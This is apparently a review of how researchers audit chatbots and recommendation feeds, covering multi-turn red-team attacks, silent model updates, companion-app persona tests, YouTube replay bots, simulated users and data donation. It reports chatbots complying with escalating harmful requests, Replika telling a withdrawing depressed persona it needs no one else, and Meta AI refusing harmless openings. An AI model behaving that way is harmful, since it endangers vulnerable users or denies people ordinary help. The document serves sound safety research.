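An audit that tests a chatbot through both its app and its API can still mislead if the two run different models. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI against harms listed in a Canadian online safety bill. A language model played an attacker who began with an innocent topic and worked towards a harmful request over up to 20 turns. ChatGPT eventually complied in 62% of attacks through the API and 38% in the app.

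It would be natural to credit the app's safety features with the 24-point drop. But the API test used GPT-5.3-chat, while the app served the researchers' free account GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and GPT-5.5 the other 7%. The comparison therefore combines two quantities:

app rate − API rate = effect of the app's safety features + difference between the models without those features.

If the models in the app would have complied 62% of the time without its safety features, the features account for the whole drop. If they would have complied 38% of the time, the features did nothing, and if 30%, the features made them comply more often. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the features from that of the different models. They chose GPT-5.3-chat because it is more capable than one of the app's two models and less capable than the other, but capability is a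 poor guide to compliance. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, complied with only 2% of the same attacks through the API.

The 38% figure still fairly describes what that account received under attack, but it is not enough to answer the question about design that regulators and courts often ask.

### Silent updates

Even a careful result can go out of date without anyone outside the company noticing. SpiralBench tested the API version of GPT-5 in mid-August 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues tested it again in early October using the same 14 openings. With GPT-5 grading both sets, the model's negative behaviours outweighed its positive ones by about ten to one in August, but by October the positive ones were ahead by a similar margin. Human graders put the October margin at only about 2.6 to one, which is still a reversal. GPT-4o's API scores hardly changed over the same period,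 so a change in the testing procedure probably doesn't explain the shift.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and some APIs return these probabilities. If they suddenly shift for an identical request, something has probably changed. The researchers checked 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they could not share details. The method does not work on consumer apps that show users only the text.

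The other option is to repeat an audit on a schedule. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) does this, tracking refusals across more than 400 issues. Repeated audits need to report results by type of harm, because an overall rate can hide changes in opposite directions. When Google released a new Gemini model during the Canadian audit, Steel and colleagues attacked both versions and found almost the same overall success rate, 58% for the old and 62% for the new. But successful attacks involving self-harm fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those involving cyberbullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. Both samples are small.

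An outdated result can also mislead a regulator. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that a company's compliance documents may describe a different model from the one it now serves. It would help if companies kept public version logs.

### A companion app

Some products have no public API for research, so researchers have to test the app itself. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) audited Replika, which offers users an artificial friend or partner. They created nine personas with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or an attachment to the misogynistic "incel" subculture. A clinical psychologist reviewed the persona descriptions, and the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate them.

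Companion apps may treat new accounts differently from established ones, so each persona began with ordinary conversation about family, work and hobbies before moving on to risky scenarios of up to 15 turns. Across 1,674 exchanges, GPT-5 classified 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful. Most of the harmful replies sounded supportive. For example, Replika told a persona with depression who was withdrawing from other people, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you."

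The 15.2% figure is less reliable than the examples. GPT-5's labels matched human ones on 86.8% of a sample of 250 exchanges, but if about 15% of replies are harmful, a classifier that called every reply harmless would be right about 85% of the time. The personas also went through several scenarios in a row on the same accounts, so what Replika had learned in one could have affected its replies in the next. Juneja and Lomidze repeated the audit on Character.AI, another companion app, and found a harmful-reply rate of 35.7%.

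### What an audit needs to record

A report that "ChatGPT" gave a bad answer is of little use unless it describes the test well enough for other researchers to repeat it. It should name the product, subscription plan, language and region, and the model used in each conversation, if the app displays it. It should also include exact dates, since a default model can change midway through a study, and full transcripts, so that others can grade them again.

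A report of a chatbot test also has to describe the account used. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that ChatGPT and Gemini can answer a prompt differently in real users' sessions than through an API, because the apps personalise their replies. A blank account with memory switched off is easy to reproduce but resembles a new user's. An account with a long history is closer to a regular user's, but its earlier conversations can contaminate later tests. Steel and colleagues often could not switch memory off and could not open a fresh account for every attack. They found no reply that referred to an earlier test, but memory could still have influenced the replies.

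Researchers need to run each test more than once because the same test can produce different verdicts. In the Canadian audit, repeating an attack with the same goal produced a mix of success and failure in 27% of cases, partly because the attacker wrote new messages each time. Klem and Peters sent identical prompts to the apps three times. On the three measures that GPT-4o judged, the verdicts from all three runs matched in only 76% of cases.

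If a chatbot gives a harmful reply in a fraction p of independent runs, the chance that n runs all look safe is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a chatbot responds unsafely 20% of the time, three test runs will all look safe about half the time. In the Canadian audit, Meta AI resisted all 12 attempts to elicit harmful responses about self-harm, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Meta AI also blocked many conversations at a harmless opening message, so audits should record wrongly refused requests too.

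### Why the rate of bad replies is not a rate of harm

Replika's 15.2% comes from scenarios that Juneja and Lomidze deliberately chose to be high-risk, a method they describe as stress testing. The rate was 62.5% when a persona with an eating disorder talked about compensating for food, and zero in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, so a different mix of scenarios would have produced a different total. The 15.2% therefore does not show what share of Replika's users come to harm, or what share of the replies they receive are harmful.

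To get from test results to harm among users, researchers would need to add up, over every kind of conversation,

how common it is × how often the chatbot replies badly × how much a bad reply raises the chance of harm.

A chatbot audit estimates only how often replies are harmful in the kinds of conversations it tests. Suppose that one in 200 conversations on a companion app resembles the test scenarios, and that 15% of replies in those conversations are harmful, compared with 0.1% in all others. If all conversations are equally long, about 0.17% of all replies are harmful, and more than half of the harmful replies occur in conversations unlike the ones tested.

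The last quantity depends on what would have happened otherwise. The attacker in the Canadian audit was a determined user seeking harmful material, and a real person like that might find it elsewhere if the chatbot refused. But a lonely user who never asked to be told that they need no one else might not have heard it otherwise. The test can also understate the danger, because 20 turns with a new account may not reproduce what happens after months of daily conversation.

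## Bots that replay real users' histories

In all the tests described so far, researchers had to invent the users, so the results depended on how realistic those users were. Researchers studying feeds can avoid this by having a bot watch the videos a real person watched, in the same order, which gives the platform much the same evidence about the bot's tastes. The bot can then do something the person did not do.

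Hosseinmardi and colleagues call this a counterfactual bot. They used it to study whether YouTube's recommendations draw people towards political extremes, which has long been disputed.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

In the sock-puppet audits, YouTube's recommendations were politically slanted but drifted little towards the extremes. Another team asked real people to log in to their own accounts and click on recommendations by a fixed rule. In that audit, people's politics were only modestly linked to the slant of their recommendations, which leaned centre-right for everyone, according to a review of the evidence in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

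Panel studies, which track what volunteers watch over months or years, gave less reason to blame YouTube. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), by Hosseinmardi and some of the same colleagues, found that far-right news took up only 0.17% of viewing in 2016 and 0.30% in 2019. Panel studies also found that people did not, on average, watch more radical content as a session went on. Those who did watch it tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web, which suggests that they already had these tastes when they came to YouTube.

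Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that neither panels nor audits can show what the recommender causes. A panel records only people's choices, and it cannot show what they would have watched without recommendations. An audit records what an account that follows set rules receives, but it has no matching user who ignored the recommendations for comparison. If that user would have found equally partisan videos, the recommender did not cause the bias the audit found.

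The effect probably also depends on the user, so it is hard for auditors to choose whom to imitate. Heavy viewers of extreme content are too rare to appear in most surveys, and an invented viewer may watch far more of it than any real person does.

### The design

The viewing records came from a US panel run by Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, which tracked the desktop browsing of 87,988 people from October 2021 to December 2022. Hosseinmardi and colleagues took everyone who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos and cut 24,871 sequences of 120 videos from their records. They grouped the sequences by the politics of the first 60 videos only. Using all 120 would have selected people partly because their later viewing was extreme, and the later viewing was what they wanted to compare.

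The researchers chose 125 sequences, which they call focal users, for the main experiment. Of these, 32 were almost entirely centrist and 93 contained substantial far-right viewing. Only 144 sequences in the whole collection, from 90 people, were heavy in far-right videos, so a random sample of 125 would have included hardly any. The researchers later weighted the results to reflect how common each type of sequence was.

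For each focal user, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos. The control bot then watched the person's actual next 60. The other three followed only recommendations. One always took the first video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar's top 30, and one picked at random from the homepage's top 15. Because identical accounts can receive different recommendations, the researchers ran the experiment an average of 2.6 times per focal user, producing 1,304 trajectories.

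Each video took the partisanship score of its channel. Scores averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Videos between −0.08 and 0.08 counted as centrist, and those above 0.16 as far-right. The quantity of interest is

preference = y(control) − y(algorithm),

where each y is the average score of the videos that a bot watched in the second half.

Suppose a man's next 60 videos include 30 far-right ones, each scoring 0.20, and 30 that score zero. The control bot's average is 0.10. The bot that follows the sidebar watches 12 far-right videos and 48 that score zero, for an average of 0.04. The preference is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06, so the man chose more partisan videos than the sidebar would have given him. An ordinary audit would have recorded only the bot's 12 far-right videos, and researchers might have concluded that the feed was biased, while a panel would have recorded only the man's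 30.

Copying an account and then letting the copies diverge also works on other platforms. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) did this on TikTok to compare the app's controls over its feed, but it cloned test accounts rather than those of real users.

### What the bots found

The preference was positive for all three rules.

| Rule after the first 60 videos | Preference | Confidence interval | Change for each far-right video in the first 60 |
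|---|---|---|---|
| First in sidebar | 0.029 | 0.027 to 0.032 | +0.003 |
| Random from sidebar | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 | +0.003 |
| Random from homepage | 0.047 | 0.045 to 0.050 | +0.002 |

These gaps are modest, with 0.029 at about a third of a standard deviation. Each is the gap predicted by a regression that includes each person's history, with the other terms set to zero, so it is not a simple average over viewers. For the first-in-sidebar rule, ten more far-right videos in the first half would widen the gap by about 0.03, doubling it. Among centrist viewers, the bots and the control differed little.

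The gap stayed the same over the 60 steps. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found similar results for viewers of far-left content, and for far-right viewers whose bots also subscribed to their favourite channels.

They then used the bots to explain a pattern from the earlier panel study, in which people who watched several far-right videos in a row went on to watch more. The recommender might have overreacted to the run of videos, or the person's interests might have changed. After most such runs, the gap between the control and the rule-following bots widened, so the researchers attribute the later viewing to the person's interests.

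### How soon far-right recommendations fade

A second experiment tested what happens when someone loses interest in far-right videos. Bots followed a far-right user's history for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a moderate user's history. The researchers measured the "forgetting time", the number of videos after the switch before the recommendations looked like those of a moderate user with no far-right history.

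In the sidebar this took about 30 videos, whether the earlier history was short or long. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a small share of far-right videos 90 videos after the switch. Far-right recommendations there faded more slowly for bots with the longer history. Hosseinmardi explained in *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, an interview with Reissman and Gardiner, that the sidebar depends more on the current video and the homepage more on the user's preferences.

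But the bots switched completely and never clicked on the far-right videos that remained. A person trying to give them up might click on one in a weak moment, and the feed could respond by offering more. Thirty videos is therefore closer to a best case than a typical one. Because the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, the figure also doesn't show how many days a real user's feed would take to change.

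### The control is not a user without recommendations

Hosseinmardi and colleagues describe the missing counterfactual as what a user would have viewed without algorithmic recommendations. The control bot does not supply it because, in their notation, the control outcome is what the real user watched with the sidebar and homepage in view. The user may have reached some of the 60 videos by clicking on recommendations, and years of earlier recommendations may have influenced the user's tastes before the record began.

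The experiment therefore estimates the effect of replacing a person's choices with a clicking rule. The effect of the recommender is a different estimand:

effect of recommendations = y(normal use) − y(no recommendations).

In the invented example, the man's average under normal use was 0.10. If he would have watched only nine far-right videos without recommendations, his average would have been 0.03, so the recommender made his viewing considerably more partisan. If he would have sought out 36, his average would have been 0.12, so the recommender made his viewing less partisan. The bots' estimate of his preference is 0.06 in both cases.

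The first case could easily arise if a person looks through 30 mostly moderate suggestions and always picks the most extreme one. A bot that clicks on the top suggestion would end up with moderate videos, while the person would discover channels he might never have searched for. Other evidence suggests that recommendations are not the main route to extreme videos, since viewers often reach them through subscriptions or links from other sites. But as Liu, Hu and colleagues point out, recommendations could still have introduced people to the channels.

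*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit of Twitter that came closer to providing the missing baseline. Some test accounts expanded their networks using the "Who to Follow" suggestions, while others ignored the suggestions and expanded by a random process. The accounts that ignored the suggestions ended up with more homogeneous networks, but the comparison again depends on how well invented behaviour represents real users.

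Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of the YouTube study, accurately described its result on X when he wrote that someone who followed recommendations at random would probably watch less radical content than they typically do. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quoted him, but its headline is about people, and the study established the result only for bots following a rule.

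### Nobody clicks blindly

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) had already shown why blind clicking can mislead. It simulated 600 users choosing among 600 items that ranged from far left to far right, with a recommender that suggested whatever similar users had consumed. Extreme items appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest.

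When users picked at random from the suggestions, extreme items became more common. For users who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users instead picked according to their tastes, they chose extreme items no more often than they would have without a recommender. The same recommender could therefore look harmful in an audit but not in a panel, which may explain why the two kinds of study disagreed.

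Unlike the bot experiment, the simulation has an explicit baseline without recommendations. For each user and topic, it is

baseline share = total appeal of the topic's items ÷ total appeal of all items.

If a topic's baseline share is 25% but it makes up 50% of what the user consumes, the recommender has amplified it. This baseline assumes that people without a recommender could choose from the entire catalogue, which nobody can do on YouTube. The simulation also gives users fixed tastes. Ribeiro and colleagues present it as proof that such an explanation is possible, not as a realistic model of YouTube. On the real site, the rule-following bots watched less partisan videos than the people they had copied. But the simulation shows that how users choose can reverse a conclusion about the recommender.

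In a later study, *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, Habib and Nithyanand (2025) gave test accounts emotional preferences that guided which videos they selected. They found that recommendations reinforced negative emotions. A feed could therefore moderate the politics of what people watch and still show angry viewers more videos that provoke anger.

### Less partisan or less political?

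A bot's partisanship score can fall because it moved from far-right news to balanced news, or because it stopped watching news altogether. A feed that recommended only cooking videos would probably score near zero, and the method would then assign every far-right viewer a large positive preference.

YouTube's recommendations may well drift from politics towards entertainment. *Auditing Entertainment Traps on YouTube* (Huang and Yang, 2024) analysed 1.7 million "up next" recommendations from 2019 and estimated that entertainment videos were three times as likely to appear as news. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) found a similar drift from politics to entertainment in YouTube's short-video feed. Neither audit followed real users' histories, so neither shows how much of the moderation in the bot experiment came from a change of subject. Researchers could find out by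 reporting the share of political videos and their slant separately.

If the concern is exposure to extremist videos, the distinction hardly matters, because either change reduces that exposure. The distinction matters more for the claim that recommendations are moderating, which readers may take to mean that YouTube shows partisans a wider range of political views.

### An older YouTube

Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their bots in early 2023 on viewing records from 2021 and 2022. This gap could have affected the comparison. The control bot watched videos that people had chosen partly around the November 2022 midterm elections, while the other bots received recommendations from a quieter political season. Repeating the experiment would not remove that difference.

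The researchers also limit their conclusions to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce what it called borderline content. The study therefore cannot establish whether earlier claims about radicalisation were right at the time. The panel data excluded viewing on phones, and the researchers gave every video on a channel the same partisanship score.

Recent publications can also describe an older version of YouTube. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), for example, audits French news recommendations during the 2022 presidential campaign. Its bots started with no viewing history, so it cannot update the comparison with real users either.

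### Changing what real people are recommended

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) used replayed histories to prepare an experiment on real people. They trained 8,600 bots on the records of 215 users, then had the bots play extra videos from balanced news channels. Playing one every ten minutes increased news recommendations by up to 49%.

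The researchers then built this into a browser extension, which played news videos in the background to change the recommendations of a random group of volunteers. Over two weeks, these volunteers watched about one more news video per active day than the control group. The change in recommendations therefore affected what people watched, although the bot experiment had suggested that preferences largely determine viewing.

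Preferences still strongly influenced which news people chose. Before the intervention, the videos recommended to conservatives had an average slant of 0.25 on this study's scale, while the videos they watched averaged 0.56. Recommendations can therefore affect how much news people watch even when people choose more partisan videos than the feed offers.

### From viewing to belief

Bots that replay real users' histories, like other test accounts, cannot show whether videos change anyone's beliefs. The method also takes a person's tastes as given. If the feedback loop between recommendations and viewing slowly changed those tastes, researchers using this method would count the change as the person's own preference.

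Short experiments on people have found little change in attitudes. The extra news in Yu and colleagues' study had no detectable effect on polarisation or the other attitudes they surveyed. Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site resembling YouTube and recommended videos about gun control or the minimum wage, giving some people a more one-sided selection than others. The more one-sided recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and the researchers do not rule out effects from longer exposure or on a small group of vulnerable users.

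In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) asked 1,100 US adults in August 2021, and again a year later, how far they would support illegal or violent action for their views. They also obtained the participants' YouTube histories for the year between. They compared 52 people whose answers had become markedly more extreme with 286 whose answers had changed little. The videos in the first group's histories contained 6.8% more language expressing anger and 13% more expressing grievance.

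This is evidence about belief, which the bots could not provide, but confounding is again possible because people who were already becoming angrier may have sought out angrier videos. The researchers also classed people as more extreme if their largest shift was more than one standard deviation above the average, a rule that would pick out some people even if everyone's answers had merely fluctuated. The anger in the first group's viewing fell over the year while it rose in the other group's, which is hard to reconcile with a feed that steadily led the first group to angrier videos.

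## Simulated users in chatbot conversations

A bot can replay someone's YouTube history, since a video stays the same whoever watches it, but researchers cannot replay a recorded chat against a different chatbot, because the user's later messages depend on the chatbot's replies. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has stopped taking his medication and has never felt better. The chatbot congratulates him, and he writes back that he knew it would understand and that he is quitting his job tomorrow. To learn how a more cautious chatbot would have handled him, a researcher can send it his first message. But if the new chatbot asks how he has been sleeping, his recorded second message no longer fits, and nobody knows what he would have written instead.

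### Who writes the next message?

The simplest way to avoid needing a simulated user is to compare single replies. Researchers keep a real conversation up to some point, ask a second chatbot for the next reply, and compare it with the original chatbot's reply. This method doesn't show how the conversation would have continued after the new reply.

Researchers can send every chatbot the same recorded or scripted messages in their original order, even when the messages don't fit the chatbot's replies. Alternatively, a language model can play the user and respond to each reply, as Kimi K2 did with GPT-4o and GPT-5. This keeps the conversation coherent, but the chatbots no longer receive the same messages.

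Researchers must also give a simulated user a character, which they can invent or base on a reported case or a real person's chats. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built personas from chat histories donated by 22 people. In 14,256 simulations, each covering 60 sessions, a persona talked to an assistant that remembered earlier sessions. Some runs included a scripted crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. After a crisis, the assistant matched its advice to the persona's readiness less well than in the same stretch of control runs without a crisis, mainly because it recommended things too early.

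Reviewers who did not know which messages were real judged 87.9% of the simulated messages and 88.0% of the real ones faithful to the persona. This is good evidence that the everyday conversation, which came from the donated histories, was realistic. But the crises and recoveries were scripted, and the researchers set the odds of each kind of recovery themselves.

### Branching a conversation

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to study which messages make a conversation go wrong. The researchers wrote 30 user profiles, each combining a vulnerability (such as depression, psychosis or mania) with an aim (such as getting permission for something risky). Claude Sonnet 4.5 played these users in 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, accessed through APIs. Claude models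 also scored how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

The researchers then went back and changed single messages:

1. They found the first chatbot reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more.
2. They kept everything before the message they planned to change.
3. Claude wrote a calmer version of either the user's preceding message or the chatbot's reply.
4. The same chatbot continued from both the original and the calmer version.
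5. They compared the scores of the two branches.

Both changes made the chatbot's next reply less concerning. Changing the user's message had an effect of about 1.7 standard deviations of the paired differences, compared with about 0.4 for changing the chatbot's reply. A t-statistic depends on the number of conversations as well as the size of the effect, so these figures are the paired t-statistics (−38.29 and −9.33) divided by the square root of that number, ignoring sign. The paper gives the number as 518 in one place and 482 in another, but both lead to the same rounded figures. After a calmer chatbot reply, the chatbot's next five replies scored an estimated 0.41 points lower on the ten-point scale, with no clear sign that the effect was fading.

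In the first experiment, the researchers had picked replies because they scored badly, so a second attempt would tend to score better by luck alone. To control for this, they generated new replies to both the original and the changed user message, and compared those.

Researchers can measure how much the wording of a user's message affects the chatbot's next reply by rewriting the message and keeping the chatbot and the earlier conversation the same. They do not have to guess how the user would react. The large effect shows that these chatbots respond strongly to what users say. It does not support a company that blames the user, because the chatbot's earlier replies had helped to produce the user's message, and the experiment does not show that the user would have written it without them.

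Rewriting the chatbot's reply identifies something more complicated. Let r be the original reply and r′ the calmer one, let u and u′ be what the simulated user writes after each, and let S be the score of the chatbot's next reply. Then

S(r′, u′) − S(r, u) = [S(r′, u) − S(r, u)] + [S(r′, u′) − S(r′, u)].

The first bracket is the chatbot's response to its own earlier words, with the user's message unchanged. The second is the effect of the user writing something different. The experiment measures only their sum. Adding a branch in which the user's original message follows the calmer reply would separate the two, although that message might read oddly there.

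The second bracket is less trustworthy because Claude played the user, with instructions to stay in character and draw the chatbot into a safety failure. A real person might find a calmer reply reassuring, or take offence and leave, but the simulated user would usually try again. The lasting effect of one better reply could therefore be larger or smaller in real conversations than the 0.41 points measured here.

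The choice of simulator matters as well. When GPT-5 replaced the original simulated user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score as a target rose from 1.02 to 1.9. It had been the safest chatbot in the original audit, and 1.9 was still well below the runner-up's 3.02.

### MIT's simulations of reported cases

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) starts from 18 publicly reported cases in which someone came to harm after using a chatbot, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. The researchers, most of them at the MIT Media Lab, had no access to company data. Wong reports in *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* that one of them, Pat Pataranutaporn, presented the work as a first step in the absence of better evidence.

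The researchers turned the 18 cases into 2,160 scenarios by varying the user's age, sex, income and circumstances. GPT-5 wrote all the user's messages in advance, following clinical descriptions of how each condition gets worse. The researchers sent these messages in sequence to four models and collected 157,054 exchanges. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. It classed 37% of replies as worsening the situation, 53% as improving it and 10% as neutral, excluding the opening small talk. The share classed as improving the situation averaged 87% across the six problems for GPT-5 and 26% for Euryale, a model popular for role-play.

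"Worsening" here is a judgement about a chatbot's reply. The simulated users' decline was scripted, so it did not depend on what the chatbot wrote. In one scenario, a young child becomes dependent on a chatbot and writes, "You remembered Olive's name yesterday!", even if the model being tested never mentioned Olive, her puppy. Even a chatbot that handled the first stage perfectly would face the same crisis at the last. The design allows a clean comparison of how four models respond to the same deteriorating user, but it cannot show that any of them would have prevented the deterioration.

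It also assumes that chatbots contributed to the original 18 outcomes. One of the cases appears to be Adam Raine's, in which OpenAI disputes that its chatbot contributed. The collection includes no users who received similar replies and came to no harm, so it cannot be used to determine which replies are dangerous. GPT-5-mini also received each scenario's expected bad outcome but not the earlier conversation, which may have led it to classify harmless replies as harmful.

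*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), a larger project from the same laboratory and others, lets the simulated user respond to each reply. Across 48,540 six-turn conversations, ten models avoided the harmful behaviour under test 53.1% of the time. ImpactBench, too, scores what models do and, despite its name, does not measure effects on people.

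### How simulated users differ from real ones

The best evidence on realism comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers with 31 simulated users on the same 165 airline and retail tasks, such as changing a flight. The same AI agent served both groups. The paper's index averages six scores out of 100: four for the user's behaviour, one for whether the agent succeeds about as often as it does with people, and one for whether simulated users rate the service as people do. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

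Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran 18 of the retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They sorted the tasks into difficulty levels and calculated

calibration error = sum over levels of (share of human attempts at that level × |success rate with people − success rate with simulated users|).

The error was 11.7 percentage points for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black Americans who spoke African American English. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for the first group and 39.4% for the second. The simulation produced a single set of success rates for all users, so it could not reveal this gap. Among people aged 18 to 34, the error was 15.6 points in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English.

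Some of the error is probably due to chance, because the researchers assigned each task's difficulty level from only five simulated runs. The agent may have failed some tasks all five times through bad luck. Such luck cannot explain the difference between dialects, though, because both groups attempted tasks from the same pool. Changing the model that played the user also changed the agent's success rate across all the retail tasks, from 67.0% with one version of Claude to 75.9% with another.

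*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of topics. Seven kinds of simulated user attempted the tasks from about 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 areas, including travel, job applications and health. The table compares some of the three studies' results.

| Measure | Real people | Simulated users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
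| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages with a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Words written per conversation | 150 | 90 to 2,102 | Liu and colleagues |
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% | Zhou and colleagues |

Most simulated users volunteered more information, gave more praise and complained less than real users, so a chatbot tested on them can look better than it is. Some of the extra praise that Liu and colleagues found may be due to the chatbots rather than the users, because their simulated users talked to GPT-4o-mini and the real users had talked to other chatbots.

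More detailed instructions do not reliably help. When Liu and colleagues gave some simulators a persona written for the task, the simulators matched people less closely in how much personal information they revealed. For GPT-5.2, the mismatch rose from 58.0 to 91.5, where zero is a perfect match. A model trained on real users' messages came closer to people on most measures, but it scored only 62.0 in the customer-service study.

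*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to training that makes language models helpful, even when they play someone who isn't. The researchers tested whether models could tell when real users would give up, using 735 conversations that had ended after eight turns. The best model named the right turn in 10.7% of them, slightly worse than picking one of the eight turns at random. The researchers then adjusted a smaller model's internal activity to make it behave more like a user. It gave up more often, but its timing hardly improved.

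### From customer service to distress

A conversation about returning a pair of shoes is very different from one with a user in a mental health crisis. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to clinical or open-ended social conversations. Only 62 of the conversations that Liu and colleagues collected were about mental health, and all 62 centred on a task.

It is unclear whether errors in the simulation would make a chatbot look safer or more dangerous than it is. An overly agreeable simulated user might accept a suggestion to call a helpline more readily than a desperate person would, making a cautious chatbot look more effective than it is. It might also follow a sycophantic chatbot into a delusion that a real person would have resisted, making that chatbot look too dangerous. The studies of shopping and travel also do not establish how people conceal distress or grow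 attached to a chatbot over months.

*The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models playing psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total scores on symptom questionnaires. The models' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the people's. On a standard depression questionnaire, people with high scores often lack some symptoms entirely, but simulated patients with the same scores reported all of the first eight symptoms at least 99% of the time. Models told that their depression was mild typically scored 12, which counts as moderate.

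Healthy people reproduce the variation in patients' answers much better than models do. In one dataset, students told to fake an injury for money answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores. Models did so at most 37% as often. Giving a model a real patient's symptoms to put into words restored half to two thirds of the missing variation.

This matters for safety tests because a patient with every symptom is easy to recognise. In MIT's simulations, the models responded worse to the first signs of distress than to most of the later stages. An audit that uses only "average" patients could therefore miss the people chatbots are most likely to fail.

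Simulated patients can be far too alike even if clinicians rate every message as realistic, so asking clinicians whether a simulated user seems real will not expose this problem. The 27 doctors who rated messages for Weilnhammer and colleagues found 80% of the messages broadly plausible or genuine. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians gave simulated users' communication style a median of only 3 out of 5.

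### Testing the simulated user's reactions

Simulated users let researchers compare several chatbots' responses to the same scenario without putting anyone at risk, but they cannot show how a human mind would have changed. When a simulated user's messages become more paranoid after a flattering reply, the change is a language model's prediction of what such a person might write next. The prediction may be right, but researchers have not observed anyone becoming paranoid.

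Researchers could test such predictions, but they would first need to decide what to compare the predictions with. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a chatbot safety test, points out that therapy transcripts are a poor standard because people address chatbots more directly than they do therapists. *PSI-Bench* (2026) already checks simulated patients with depression against human data, but it is meant for training counsellors.

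Zhou and colleagues suggest that researchers comparing chatbots run the full test with simulated users, repeat a smaller, varied part of it with people, and see whether the ranking holds. They also recommend evaluating a simulator on conversations from people whose conversations were not used to improve it.

Claims about how a conversation would have unfolded need a harder test, because the simulator has to get the user's reaction to a changed reply right. Researchers could randomly give consenting volunteers one of two replies, r or r′, and measure something in their next message, such as how firmly they hold a belief. If M is the average of that measure, the simulator's error is

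[M(r′) − M(r)] for simulated users − [M(r′) − M(r)] for real users.

A simulator can fail this test even if its messages are convincing, and it can pass despite being consistently too polite, because a constant bias cancels out. Passing would justify using the simulator for similar people and similar replies. To draw conclusions about depression or delusions, researchers would also have to follow the volunteers for weeks and measure their health, because people can write calmer messages without feeling calmer.

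Researchers could not ethically give people in acute danger a reply they expected to do harm, so this test will remain incomplete for the users who matter most. Real transcripts allow a weaker check. Researchers can hide a distressed user's next message, have the simulator write it, and compare the simulated messages with the real ones over many conversations. This would test the simulator on people in distress, but only with the chatbot replies those users actually received.

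## Conversation and browsing records donated by users

Researchers can find out what a deployed system gives real people by asking them for their records. In this method, called data donation, users obtain their own history from a service and share some or all of it with researchers. Donated records can show what real users were exposed to, which test accounts and simulated users cannot. Most of these records also date from before the donor had heard of the study, so the donor was not acting differently because of it.

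Chat records are more complete than viewing records, which usually omit the recommendations a person ignored. A ChatGPT transcript contains both what the user typed and what the chatbot replied.

### How the records reach researchers

Some researchers rely on Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users who requested their histories from OpenAI and uploaded them to the researchers' website. Half of the donors lived in the United States, so the method also relied on OpenAI offering the export there.

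Companies design these export files to satisfy users' requests, not to serve as research data. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the files' layout and completeness differ between services and change over time, so software that reads this year's export may fail on next year's.

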